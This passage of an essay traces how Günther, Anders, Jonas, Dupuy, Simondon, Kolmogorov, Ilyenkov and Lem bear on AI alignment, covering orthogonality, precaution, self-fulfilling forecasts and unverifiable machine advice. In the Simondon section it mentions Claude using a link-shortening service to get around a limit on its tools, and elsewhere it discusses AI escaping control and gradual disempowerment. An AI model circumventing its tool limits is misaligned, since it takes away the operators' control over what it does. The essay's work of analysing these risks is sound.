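
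### Knowing and willing

Günther wrote *Cognition and Volition* in English, and published a short version in 1971 and the full text in 1979. He began with an old dispute over whether reason or will comes first. Thomas Aquinas held that the will follows what the intellect recognises as good. Duns Scotus replied that a will governed by the intellect cannot make real decisions. Günther thought neither side could win, because both treated reason and will as separate faculties. He held that they are "the very same activity of the Mind" seen from two viewpoints, because nobody can think without a will to think or want something without some idea of it.

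Whether a living system's activity appears as cognition or volition depends on how complex its environment is relative to the system. When the environment has the more complex structure, it determines what happens and the system can only register it, which is cognition. When the environment is less complex and leaves matters open, the system has to act, which is volition. Günther thought that willing is as fully caused as an avalanche, but that the causes pass through the system's image of the world before they produce action.

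Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, could hold even if knowing and willing are one activity. Every intelligent system may need some will without needing a particular one, just as a moving ship must have some direction but can sail at any speed in any direction. So the unity of knowing and willing does not rule out a machine that becomes vastly better at knowing while its will stays fixed on the digits of pi. Bostrom's pi machine meets Günther's conditions, since it has an image of the world and a motive for acting on it.

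Günther's "will" also differs from a final goal in Bostrom's sense. Will is a system's capacity to start something when its surroundings do not determine what it will do, while a final goal is what the system is trying to bring about. A theory of how systems come to act therefore puts few limits on which goals they pursue.

Günther claims early in the paper that subjectivity exists only between an "I" and a "you", which might mean that no machine could have a will in isolation. This was a more promising approach, but he sets it aside for simplicity. The rest of his analysis concerns "a solitary subject" in a lifeless universe, and this subject can evidently both know and will.

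Active inference, a later theory in English, shows how knowing and willing can be one process. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from about 2010. In this theory, perception and action both reduce a single quantity, roughly the mismatch between what a system expects and what it senses. The system can revise its expectations or change the world to fit them. The system's goals remain open because the theory does not fix which states of the world it prefers.

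Günther's idea is more relevant to how goals arise in practice. If a system's picture of the world and its motives develop together, training that improves its picture may also change its motives. That would affect which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, a question the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

### Günther after language models

In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, a book that borrows Günther's title, the German sociologists Vogd and Harth (2023) reread him in light of systems such as GPT-4, which they also used as a discussion partner while writing. They start from the difference between data and information. Chinese characters on a sheet of paper are data, and become information only for someone who can interpret them. One reader may find in them a sign of life from his lover, while an intelligence officer reading the same characters finds grounds for an arrest.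 Any system that turns data into information has to select and interpret, and a different system would get different information from the same data. Vogd and Harth therefore suggest crediting complex AI systems with a "subjective component".

Vogd and Harth explain that a machine's subjective component means dependence on a standpoint, not intentions or experience. But they attribute it at least to machines so complex that nobody can see how they reach their results. If that is what matters, a machine would lose its subjective component as soon as researchers worked out how it functioned. In the preface, they also expect machines to have a subjective perspective of their own soon, if some do not already. If such a perspective involves experience, dependence on a standpoint gives little support for that expectation.

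Vogd and Harth's point about control is stronger. They argue that sufficiently complex cybernetic systems inevitably develop peculiarities that nobody can predict from outside or, therefore, control in advance. Wiener had a similar worry about machines that learn, which applies whether or not the machine is a subject. Vogd and Harth include a chapter on alignment, under a heading that means "The upbringing of machines", but alignment researchers do not appear to have taken an interest in their work.

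### Why few people read him

Language only partly explains why Günther has been neglected. He published an English article on mechanical consciousness in a science-fiction magazine in 1953, and about a dozen more of his English papers appear in *Cyberphilosophy* (2004), an incomplete collection. *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* appears to have no English translation, but his logic has been available in English since 1962.

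German readers showed little more interest. The publisher printed 3,000 copies of the book in 1957, 2,000 in 1963 and 1,075 in 2002, and Kronthaler attributes the last edition to the editors' enthusiasm rather than demand. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann helped make Günther known in Germany, but Vogd and Harth note that Luhmann and others took up Günther's logic more than his ideas about machines. The paper on knowing and willing has found some use in English outside AI. Simon (2016), for example, drew on it in a conference talk about why people who know of a problem often fail to act on it.

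Günther's choice of outlets probably limited his readership. The 1962 paper came out in a volume on self-organising systems, and the full text of *Cognition and Volition* appeared in a German collection from a Hamburg publisher. By then cybernetics had split into separate disciplines and the Illinois laboratory had closed. His way of writing was another obstacle. He suspected that most readers of the 1962 paper would rather skip its two philosophical sections, but the purpose of the tables is hard to understand without them.

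*The Blind Spot*, an online note by Günther's admirers, blames AI researchers for failing to see that machine consciousness is a problem of logic. A simpler explanation for why they ignored his logic is that they had no practical need for a third value. They built machines that play chess, translate and prove theorems on two-valued hardware.

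## Anders, Jonas and Dupuy on reasoning about catastrophe, 1956 to 2002

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was, like Gotthard Günther, a philosopher whom the Nazis drove out of Germany. He thought that people were falling behind their own products, whereas Gotthard Günther thought that people gain by handing their abilities over to machines. Anders (1956) argued in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human") that people can make things whose effects they cannot imagine, feel or answer for. His main example was the hydrogen bomb. His friend Hans Jonas and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later asked how people should reason about dangers of that size.

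### The Promethean gap

A government can plan and carry out the destruction of a large city, but people who try to picture the result get a blurred image of smoke, blood and rubble, and they feel even less than they picture. Anders wrote that people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He called the distance between making and the other faculties, such as imagining and feeling, the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*). In the second volume (1980), he applied the idea to computers. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* quotes his remark that computers produce more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours.

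Anders thought the gap between making, imagining and feeling was harmless in itself, since each has a different job in life. It becomes harmful because people can extend what they make almost without limit, while imagination stretches much less and feeling hardly at all, until the three are no longer connected. When an interviewer asked a bomber pilot what he had thought about during his flight, the pilot said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Expertise does not close the gap. A president may know far more about the bomb than a miner, but Anders thought that neither could take in what the knowledge means, and that incompetent people therefore always control such weapons.

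He also thought that people stop taking in whatever they cannot influence. He wrote that thousands of Germans had probably known about the extermination camps but had lived as if they did not know, because doing anything about the camps seemed impossible. If he was right, warnings about AI will make the least impression on people who have no say in how companies build it, however good the evidence.

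As a remedy, Anders asked readers to do "moral stretching exercises", deliberately trying to imagine and feel more than they were used to. He could not describe the exercises. He also did not know whether feeling can expand at all, and he thought people could find out only by trying.

The closest English counterpart is research on scope neglect, the finding that people's concern barely rises with the number of victims. In an American study from the early 1990s, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the study in 2008, in a chapter on biases that distort judgements of global risks. The usual remedy is expected-value reasoning, which does not require people to feel the scale of a loss. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

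This works well enough in public health, where officials cannot mourn every child a vaccination programme might save and do not need to. Anders adds nothing to the calculation, but he gives a reason to distrust the people who set it up, because they decide what counts as a loss and how large it is. If they feel almost nothing at the thought of a destroyed city, they may leave out much of what is bad about it.

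Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames human beings in general and overlooks capitalism and class conflict. The objection also applies to AI, because a few companies decide what to build, and competition between them explains some of what Anders would attribute to weak imagination.

### Shame and the electric brain

In March 1942 Anders toured a technical exhibition in California with a companion he calls T. Whenever a complicated machine started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. He coined the term "Promethean shame" for the shame people feel before the superior quality of things they have made. Some years later a dying patient complained to him that doctors could not preserve people like fruit or keep spare ones in stock. Light bulbs and AI models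 have an advantage over people in this respect, because they can be replaced with exact copies.

Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a new emotion. Anders admitted that he exaggerated on purpose, as a microscope does, to bring out changes that were still hard to see. The idea still suggests why people might give machines control without being forced or paid to, since people who see their own judgement as an inferior product may want to replace it. In the 1990s, psychologists writing in English began to document a related tendency, automation bias, in which people follow a computer's advice even when they can see evidence that contradicts it.

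Anders's main example was General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War and proposed measures that could have started a third world war. In Anders's telling, the Americans took the decision from MacArthur and gave it to an "electric brain". They fed it economic data on both sides. The machine could handle only quantities, so they left out whether the war would be just, and entered deaths and devastation as profits or losses. Within seconds it calculated that the war would be bad business. Anders called this the most momentous defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, even though the answer was merciful. He thought people had degraded themselves by putting the question to a thing and waiting for its verdict.

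There is no computer in the usual history of MacArthur's dismissal. According to *MacArthur vs. Truman*, President Truman feared a wider war, clashed repeatedly with the general and finally dismissed him. Anders acknowledged that a later part of his story, in which MacArthur takes revenge on machines by running an office-machine company, might be fiction. He told the part about the electric brain as fact, but it is better read as a thought experiment.

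On that reading, half of the argument is out of date. Today's language models can discuss the justice of a war as readily as its cost, so handing them a decision no longer means dropping the moral questions. The other half concerns who makes the final decision. A general who consults a computer can ask for its reasons and overrule it. But if he has agreed beforehand to accept its answer, he acts only with its permission, even when the answer is yes. Gradual disempowerment could consist largely of such agreements, most of them about much smaller matters than war. Wiener had given a similar warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he opposed letting machines decide people's conduct before anyone had examined how the machines would act.

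Anders's work appeared in English piece by piece. He restated the gap in "Theses for the Atomic Age", which the *Massachusetts Review* published in 1962. Christopher John Müller's translation of the first volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, came out in December 2025, sixty-nine years after the original. An unofficial translation of the second volume, *The obsolescence of man*, has been on the website libcom since January 2015. In 2017, Fuchs still described the work as unpublished in English in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. Alignment researchers don't appear to have used any of these versions, though they got the point about large numbers from psychology.

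### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) had studied with Anders at Marburg and later taught in New York. Anders wanted people to feel more fear, and Jonas tried to show them how to act on it. He began *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) with the reach of modern technology, whose effects cover the planet and last for centuries. In his English essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he observes that the ancients could plough the earth and fish the sea without exhausting either, so their ethics could deal mainly with neighbours and the near future. Theis (2019) lists the forces that Jonas thought drive modern technology forward, among them competition, population growth and the hope of an ever better life.

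People alive today can decide whether anyone will live later, and Jonas held that this power gives them a duty. He argued that there ought to be beings capable of responsibility, and that those who exist now must make sure that others follow. He did not derive this duty from the rights of future people, because those who do not exist have no rights yet. His model was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges the people who can care for it, although they have promised it nothing. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the English edition of his book, grounds the duty in metaphysics, not religion. Readers who doubt that a fact about the world can oblige them to do anything will need another basis for it.

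Jonas thought people learn what they should protect more easily from threats to it than from reflecting on the good, much as they notice the value of health when they fall ill. He called this the heuristics of fear, meaning fear as a way of finding things out. Because a remote catastrophe that will happen to strangers does not frighten anyone by itself, Jonas made it a duty to imagine the danger and let oneself be moved by it, which comes close to Anders's exercises. Critics have read Jonas's view as an ethics of irrational emotion. Foddai, in *Euristica della paura e vincolo dell'incertezza* ("The heuristics of fear and the constraint of uncertainty"), replies that fear in Jonas's sense is a form of knowledge.

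Suppose a company offers AI systems that would bring up children and keep them healthy and cheerful. People who recoil from the offer may discover that they care about human beings raising children, which they might never have listed among their values. They can then examine that value. Their reaction alone doesn't prove it sound, since people have also recoiled from vaccination. Expected-value reasoning needs this step because it can't account for a loss that nobody has thought to include.

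Jonas held that when the existence or essential character of humanity is at stake, people must give prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss. He argued that a great gamble has many ways to fail and few to succeed, and that technical developments gather momentum, so people may lose the chance to correct a mistake. His main reason was that nobody may stake the existence of everyone, though individuals may risk their own lives. With stakes this high, he thought a decision-maker should treat a serious possibility of disaster as a certainty. He allowed a statesman to risk a whole nation to save it from destruction, but not to make it greater.

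Jonas's rule sometimes forbids what expected-value reasoning approves. Suppose a new technology would certainly save 10 million lives but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the expected loss is 8 million lives, so expected-value reasoning approves the technology and Jonas forbids it. Including 100 billion future people raises the expected loss to 108 million, and both forbid it. If the chance of extinction is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to about 1.1 million lives, even counting future people, and expected-value reasoning approves the technology again. Jonas still forbids it, because his rule does not weaken as the danger becomes less likely. He needs a threshold for what counts as a serious possibility, or any far-fetched fear could be grounds for forbidding anything.

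### When both choices could be fatal

The rule has a worse problem when refraining is also dangerous. Suppose that engineers could release a powerful AI with a 2 per cent chance of escaping control and wiping out humanity. If they withhold it, there is a 3 per cent chance that an engineered virus the AI would have stopped will wipe out humanity over the next thirty years. If the engineers treat both catastrophes as certain, the rule forbids both releasing the AI and withholding it.

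Jonas would struggle to answer that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. His model of responsibility is parents' care for their baby, and parents who let a baby starve cannot excuse themselves by saying they did nothing.

Jonas could also appeal to what he allowed the statesman, which would rule out releasing the AI for wealth or new medicines but permit it as a defence against the virus. The engineers would then release the AI, since the chance of extinction is 2 per cent with it and 3 per cent without it. They would in effect be following the rule Bostrom proposed in 2002, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Jonas would then be comparing probabilities instead of treating possible disasters as certain.

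A better reply uses Jonas's point about losing the chance to correct mistakes. Engineers who withhold the AI can still release it next year, but they may be unable to recall it once it is out. In the example, the virus adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. If five years of safety research would halve the AI's risk from 2 to 1 per cent, waiting would add 0.5 points of risk from the virus and remove 1 point from the AI, so the engineers should wait. If the virus were likely to appear next month, they should not wait. This gives Jonas a sensible answer, but expected-value reasoning leads to the same one if it includes the benefit of keeping options open.

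Jonas's last difference from expected-value reasoning is about who may impose a risk on others. A calculation of total gains and losses ignores whether the people who take a risk are the people who bear it. Jonas denied that one group may stake everyone's existence on its own hopes of improvement, even at good odds. A company that builds a dangerous AI to cure diseases could not answer this objection with a favourable calculation. It is harder to say who should enforce the prohibition. Jonas suggested that averting an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a noble lie, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism.

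The American writer Jonathan Schell came close to Jonas's rule in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Schell argued that people should treat the possibility of extinction through nuclear war as a certainty, because the stake is infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinite. This argument fails in the example of the AI and the virus, where both choices have an infinite expected loss, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Schell's book appeared two years before the English edition of Jonas's, but he drew on Hannah Arendt, a lifelong friend of Jonas, so the two arguments may not be fully independent.

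Jonas translated his book into English with David Herr, and the University of Chicago Press published it in 1984. Part of the argument had appeared in English before the German book, in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). Environmental writers drew on his work. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) begins with the scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who credits Jonas with the precautionary principle. Few writers on AI risk seem to have used his work, apart from the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka.

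### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy thought the main obstacle was that people do not believe what they already know. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Anders about Noah, whose warnings everyone ignores. One day Noah comes to town dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he says they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow". He is mourning them now because no one will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

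Dupuy traces the disbelief to the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches into possible paths. If people take precautions, the catastrophe stays on a path that nobody follows. It was possible but never part of the actual future, and people find it hard to fear an event that is not going to happen. Afterwards they conclude that there was no danger and mock whoever warned them. Jonas had objected to this mockery, writing of the alarmists that "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

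In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002), Dupuy proposed treating the future as being as fixed as the past. An event that has not happened and never will is then impossible, so nobody can prevent a catastrophe by turning it into a possibility that never comes about. The future still results from what people do, including how they respond to forecasts. To announce the future truthfully, a forecaster has to find one that people will bring about even though they know of it. Radio traffic reports don't meet this condition, because broadcasters warn of congestion partly so that drivers will stay away and reduce it.

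For example, suppose a flood is coming that would cost a city 100. A wall costs 10 and stops the flood nineteen times out of twenty. The table shows what happens if residents believe each forecast.

| Forecast | Expected loss if true | What people do | Does the forecast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall, and the city floods | 100 | Build the wall, since 10 + 5 is less than 100 | No |
| No wall, and the city stays dry | 0 | Build nothing | No |
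| A wall, and the city is certainly safe | 10 | Feel safe and save the 10 | No |
| A wall, and a 1-in-20 chance of a flood | 15 | Build the wall, with the danger still in view | Yes |

Only the last forecast is consistent. Dupuy likewise kept a small chance of accidental disaster in the announced future, to give people something to fear. Which forecasts are consistent depends on how people react. If the first forecast makes them despair and build nothing, it comes true and they lose 100.

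The main objection is that this reasoning doesn't need a fixed future. People build the wall in the last case because they would lose 100 without it, and that comparison uses one of the branches Dupuy wanted to abolish. If the 1-in-20 chance were settled whatever they did, the wall would be a waste of 10. Expecting to be safe also need not make clear-headed people careless, since they can believe, as a careful driver does, that they will be safe because they will take precautions.

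Dupuy could answer that most people are not so clear-headed and that thinking of the disaster as real helps them act. This psychological claim would need evidence, and it would also have to hold for people who respond to prophecies of doom by giving up.

Forecasters can handle the loop without a new theory of time by treating an announcement as an act with consequences. In 1954 the American economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing in English, showed that a public forecast can, under certain conditions, stay correct after people react to it. The nearest counterpart in alignment research is the concern that a question-answering AI system rewarded for accuracy could learn to give forecasts that come true because people believe them. In 2017 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding such a system only when nobody reads its answer.

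Dupuy's account of time goes beyond ordinary expected-value reasoning in one unusual kind of case, illustrated by Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Because the contents are already settled, taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Dupuy argued in English in 1992 that taking only the closed box can still be rational if one treats the choice as fixed and the prediction as depending on it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an American alignment researcher, recommended the same choice in 2017 using a different theory, which treats the predictor and the chooser as running the same calculation. Their theory matters for AI systems that other systems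 can predict or copy, but it adds no new reason for ordinary precautions, such as a city building a wall.

The 2002 book came out in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* in November 2022. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy applies his account of time to nuclear deterrence and argues that once a major catastrophe appears possible, people must assume it will happen. Dupuy read English writing on existential risk and cites the British astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003). Alignment researchers do not appear to have cited Dupuy.

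## French, Russian and Polish answers to cybernetics, 1958 to 1981

Anders and Jonas wanted people to take the dangers of technology more seriously. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) thought that much of the fear of machines came from not knowing how they work. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he compared educated people's attitude toward machines with xenophobia. They treat a machine as useful matter without meaning, but also suspect it of plotting against them. They insist that machines must serve, as if enslaving something were a sure way to prevent a revolt. Simondon replied that the plotting robot does not exist. He said that educated people talk about machines that threaten humanity, though they would never believe that a figure in a painting has a will of its own.

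### Why Simondon ranked automation low

Simondon called automatism "a fairly low degree of technical perfection", whereas admirers of machines usually assume that a machine is more perfect the less attention it needs. He argued that to make a machine run by itself, an engineer has to give up many of the things it could do and ways people could use it. He thought the reasons for automating were economic or social, not technical.

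Simondon thought that a better machine has a larger margin of indetermination, the part of its operation that its construction leaves open for outside information to determine. A heating system on a timer, which runs from six to eight every morning whatever the weather, has almost no margin. A thermostat gives it a larger one, because the temperature of the room then determines when the heating runs. Simondon's own example was the computer, which could extract cube roots or translate a short, simple text because its circuits allow many different connections and a program narrows them down for each task.

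A margin of this kind differs from randomness. Loose steering leaves a car's path less determined than good steering does, but it also makes the car respond worse to the driver. The closest idea in English is Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), according to which a regulator can keep a system steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets.

Language models have an enormous margin of indeterminacy, in Simondon's sense, and a prompt narrows it much as a program did in 1958. That margin also allowed Claude to use a link-shortening service to get around a limit on its tools. Simondon said little about how a machine that can respond to unforeseen situations can also act in ways its designers did not expect.

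### Conductors and slaves

Simondon wanted people to work among machines as a conductor works among musicians. A conductor sets the tempo but adjusts it to what the orchestra is playing, and can do this only because he understands the music as the players do. The players also influence one another through him. Simondon thought that machines with a wide margin of indeterminacy need a person to interpret what each one is doing and coordinate it with the others.

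He thought few people had the knowledge for this. Workers who repeat the same movements at one machine stop noticing how it works, and owners see mainly costs and results. He proposed a new profession, a sort of psychologist or sociologist of machines, and wanted children to learn about self-regulation the way they learn mathematical theorems.

*Жильбер Симондон и Эвальд Ильенков о гуманизме и технократии* ("Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on humanism and technocracy"; Timashov, 2023) quotes a passage in which Simondon also objects to mastery on moral grounds. He criticised an outlook that treats the machine as a slave used to make other slaves. People may adopt this outlook in order to free humanity, but Simondon thought it hard to become free by passing slavery on to other people, animals or machines.

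Even if the robot with evil intentions is a myth, that does not show that machines are safe, because instrumental convergence does not depend on hostile feelings. The image of the conductor is more useful, because it makes control depend on understanding what the machines are doing and not just on authority over them. However, a conductor and an orchestra work at the same speed, whereas Wiener's operators could not keep up with their machines, and understanding them better would not have been enough. Simondon also assumed that open machines would always need a living interpreter. AI agents can now divide a task and report to one another in ordinary language, so keeping a person among them has become optional, and it takes time and money.

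The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made a similar proposal in English in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. Unlike Simondon, Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary and conceded that machines might eventually do most of the thinking alone.

English readers could find Simondon's passage on slavery as early as 1964, when the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse quoted it in *One-Dimensional Man*. Ninian Mellamphy translated part of Simondon's book in 1980, and a complete translation came out in 2017. Media theorists read Simondon widely, but alignment researchers seem not to have used his work. Licklider reached the idea of human-machine partnership independently.

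### Kolmogorov's definition of thinking

In the early 1950s Soviet publications denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but by the end of the decade it was official policy. The Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959, and the Communist Party's programme of 1961 reflected the leadership's hopes for it. On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician who had laid the modern foundations of probability theory, gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University.

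Kolmogorov asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve, have emotions, want things, and set themselves tasks that their builders had not given them. He saw nothing in materialism to rule any of this out. Friedrich Engels had defined life as the mode of existence of protein bodies, which was reasonable while people knew only life on Earth. But space travellers might meet beings made of something else, and would need a definition based on what such beings do. Kolmogorov suggested that a material system should count as thinking if one can sensibly discuss problems of science or literature with it. By this definition, people can in principle build a thinking being, and a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is itself a thinking being.

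Kolmogorov wrote in a letter that his ideas were not at all new. Turing's paper on the imitation game had come out in Russian in 1960. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Ul'in (1961) also argued that thinking is a function that some other organised system might perform. Kolmogorov used a definition to answer the question of whether machines think, which Turing had set aside.

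Today's language models can discuss science and literature sensibly, so they think by Kolmogorov's definition. But a definition only settles how to use the word "think", not whether the models also experience anything.

American officials translated a good deal of this Soviet work. The paper by Borshchev and his colleagues was available in English by March 1961, before Kolmogorov gave his lecture. Russian bibliographies list the lecture in Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis's 1968 collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, which the US Army later had translated. The translations were government reports, which few philosophers would have come across. Kolmogorov's lecture is best classed as translated but unused, and alignment researchers lost little because they already had Turing's work.

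### Ilyenkov's reply

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), a Marxist philosopher who sat on the Academy's cybernetics council, first replied to cybernetics with a satire, "The Mystery of the Black Box". He wrote it in 1962, and the literary magazine *Novy Mir* rejected it. Chukhrov (2020) retells the plot in *The philosophical disability of reason*. A cyberneticist named Adam Adamich builds machines that learn and improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, eventually hears everything on Earth. Its program still requires it to improve, but space is silent, so it has nothing left to hear. The machines set up a Black Box to make such contradictions disappear. Finally, they find Adamich guilty of thinking too much, cut off his head and replace it with a device for storing data.

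The ear resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking its count after it has made enough. But Ilyenkov was criticizing the cyberneticists. He believed that thinking is largely a matter of working through contradictions, whereas his machines can only remove them.

He set out his positive argument in a 1965 article with Anatoly Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov, and in his book *Idols and Ideals* (1968). It goes roughly as follows:

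1. Thinking is something people do with their whole bodies, among other people and among things that people have made. The brain is only one of the organs they use.
2. Children learn to think by taking up practices that earlier generations developed, such as eating with a spoon, speaking and counting.
3. A machine that copies the brain therefore copies an organ of thought, and not thought.
4. To build a machine that thinks, people would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one.

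A banknote gives some idea of what Ilyenkov meant. A ten-pound note has its value because of what people do with it, so examining the paper won't reveal why it is worth ten pounds. A perfect copy would be worth nothing on an island with no economy.

Ilyenkov's evidence came from a boarding school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow. Teachers there began with shared action, guiding a child's hand as it held a spoon, and introduced language later. One former pupil, Alexander Suvorov, later earned a doctorate in psychology. A student asked him how his mind could have developed if all knowledge comes through the senses and his were damaged. Suvorov answered that he was not blind or deaf, because he saw and heard with the eyes and ears of all his friends and all humankind.

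Suvorov's case supports this answer less well than it seems to. He lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had already learned to speak in the ordinary way. His life shows how much a person can gain through other people, but not that the school built a mind almost from nothing.

In 1979, two Soviet defenders of cybernetics, Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul, responded to arguments like Ilyenkov's by saying that creative reasoning turns into formal procedure over time. Long division once took a mathematician's insight, and now a child can do it by rote. If formal procedures are former thoughts, denying that they are thought shrinks the domain of thought each time reasoning is formalized. Chukhrov answers on Ilyenkov's behalf that something changes in the process, since a child can follow the rules of division without being able to invent them. This is right about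 rote procedures but less convincing about programs that find new ones, as Claude did with the invariant subspace problem.

### Language models and the need for a culture

Ilyenkov died long before language models, which meet part of his condition in a way he did not consider. Developers train them on an enormous part of what human culture has written down, so the models can learn from the records of a civilisation without having to create one.

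Ilyenkov's condition is false as a prediction about what machines can do, because systems with no culture of their own now prove theorems, write essays and argue about Marx. But he was right that imitating a brain or programming the rules of logic would not be enough. Researchers tried for decades to write down the rules of thought, with limited success, and machines became good at conversation only after learning from millions of people's writing. Kolmogorov had expected something of this kind, and was closer to Ilyenkov on this point than their polemics suggest. He remarked in the same period that an automaton that wrote like a great poet could not be built more simply than by modelling the whole cultural development of the society that produces poets.

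Ilyenkov could still have said that a model trained on text has only the traces of thinking, just as someone who has read every cookery book has still not cooked. Pupils at Zagorsk learned to use a spoon before they learned words, while a language model learns words first and acts later, if at all, by using software tools. His defenders can hold that such a model still borrows human thought, because its sentences get their meaning from people who eat, work and raise children.

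This position is coherent, but if a system can do everything that thinking people do at a desk and still not think in Ilyenkov's sense, his theory cannot be used to judge what the system can do or how dangerous it is. It becomes a theory of what it means to take part in a human form of life. That may matter for moral status, but it does not make a machine that merely borrows its intelligence any less dangerous.

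In *Humanism and Science*, Ilyenkov also questioned whether people can add values to an intellect that has formed without them. He discussed the proposal to equip scientists with a scale of values so that science will bring only good, and thought such lessons would come too late for someone with a brilliant mind and hardly any morals. He was writing about people, but the worry also applies to language models, which developers first train on a mass of text and then train to behave well. The comparison is not exact, because that text is full of moral argument as well as science, so a model enters the second stage with plenty of material about values, good and bad. It would be worth testing whether mixing the two stages makes good behaviour more stable.

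The nearest English-language counterparts came later. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence requires a body and a situation, though he drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, not Marx. The British sociologist Harry Collins came closer in *Artificial Experts* (1990), arguing that knowledge belongs to social groups and that computers cannot become members of them.

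Ilyenkov's theory of how culture carries thought has been available in English since *Problems of Dialectical Materialism* (Ilyenkov 1977), and a complete version followed in *Dialectics of the Ideal* (2012). His writing on machines has been harder to find. International Friends of Ilyenkov offers English extracts from *Idols and Ideals* in *Ilyenkov Texts*, along with a six-page AI summary of the original, which the site included to see what AI "thinks" of itself. Alignment researchers do not appear to have used any of this. Russian philosophers are still arguing about whether a machine can think and work, as Koryakin (2025) shows in *Проблема сущности компьютерной техники как проявление понимания и развития человека* ("The problem of the essence of computer technology as a manifestation of human understanding and development").

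### Institutions as machines

Ilyenkov thought that people who feared rule by machines were afraid of something real but had misidentified it. According to Timashov, he counted the market, the state bureaucracy and other hierarchies of control as machines. He saw a capitalist economy as a machine made up of machines, in which people served as parts. Nobody in it can decide to stop competing, just as an official cannot decide to ignore the regulations. On this view, people who imagine a computer that no longer obeys its makers are describing institutions that the people in them already cannot control.

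Ilyenkov traced the trouble to relations between people, as did the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto, who later gave a Marxist account of machines. Ilyenkov's remedy was communism, which he understood as people running their own affairs, with state ownership as only the first step. Timashov also finds criticism of the Soviet Union in these passages, since the country had kept its bureaucracy.

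Wiener had already made a similar comparison in English. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he wrote that an organisation that uses people as cogs is a machine, even if its parts are flesh and blood. The book came out in Russian in 1958, so Ilyenkov may have read it. The American writer Ted Chiang restated the further claim, that fear of AI is really fear of something else, in a 2017 essay, almost certainly independently. He argued that when technology executives imagine a superintelligence that devours everything in pursuit of one goal, they are picturing their own companies.

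Even if Ilyenkov's diagnosis is correct, the danger from computers may still be real, just as a person whose fear of dogs comes from a violent father may still be facing a dangerous dog. Institutions and AI can also make each other worse, since gradual disempowerment would produce institutions that their members no longer control and that can operate without them. Ilyenkov's account makes that prospect easier to understand, but it gives no reason to fear computers less.

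### Lem and advice that nobody can check

The Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) considered what would happen if people deliberately let a machine run society. Lem (1964) discussed this under the heading of "electrocracy" in *Summa Technologiae*, a book about what technology might eventually make possible. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*.

Lem began by arguing that people once understood all their own tools. In an industrial society, no one understands every device, but somebody understands each one. Cybernetics could change this by producing regulators that work although nobody, including their designers, knows how. Engineers call such a device a black box because they know only its inputs and outputs. Lem compared it to the human body, since people walk without knowing which muscles they are using.

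Ignorance of this kind is harmless in walking, partly because mistakes show immediately, but in governing they can take decades to appear. Suppose a machine has given a government excellent advice on harvests and railways for ten years, and now recommends closing a third of the universities to prevent a crisis in thirty years' time. The ministers cannot follow its reasoning, and its record covers only questions whose answers became clear quickly. If they obey and no crisis comes, they won't know whether the closures prevented it or it was never going to happen. They still have the formal power to refuse, but they would have to explain why they overruled an adviser that has always been right, and they have no grounds to give.

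This can happen without the machine deceiving anyone. The machine may also be right, in which case refusing its advice would do harm. But the ministers would trust it just as much if it had subtly misunderstood what they wanted.

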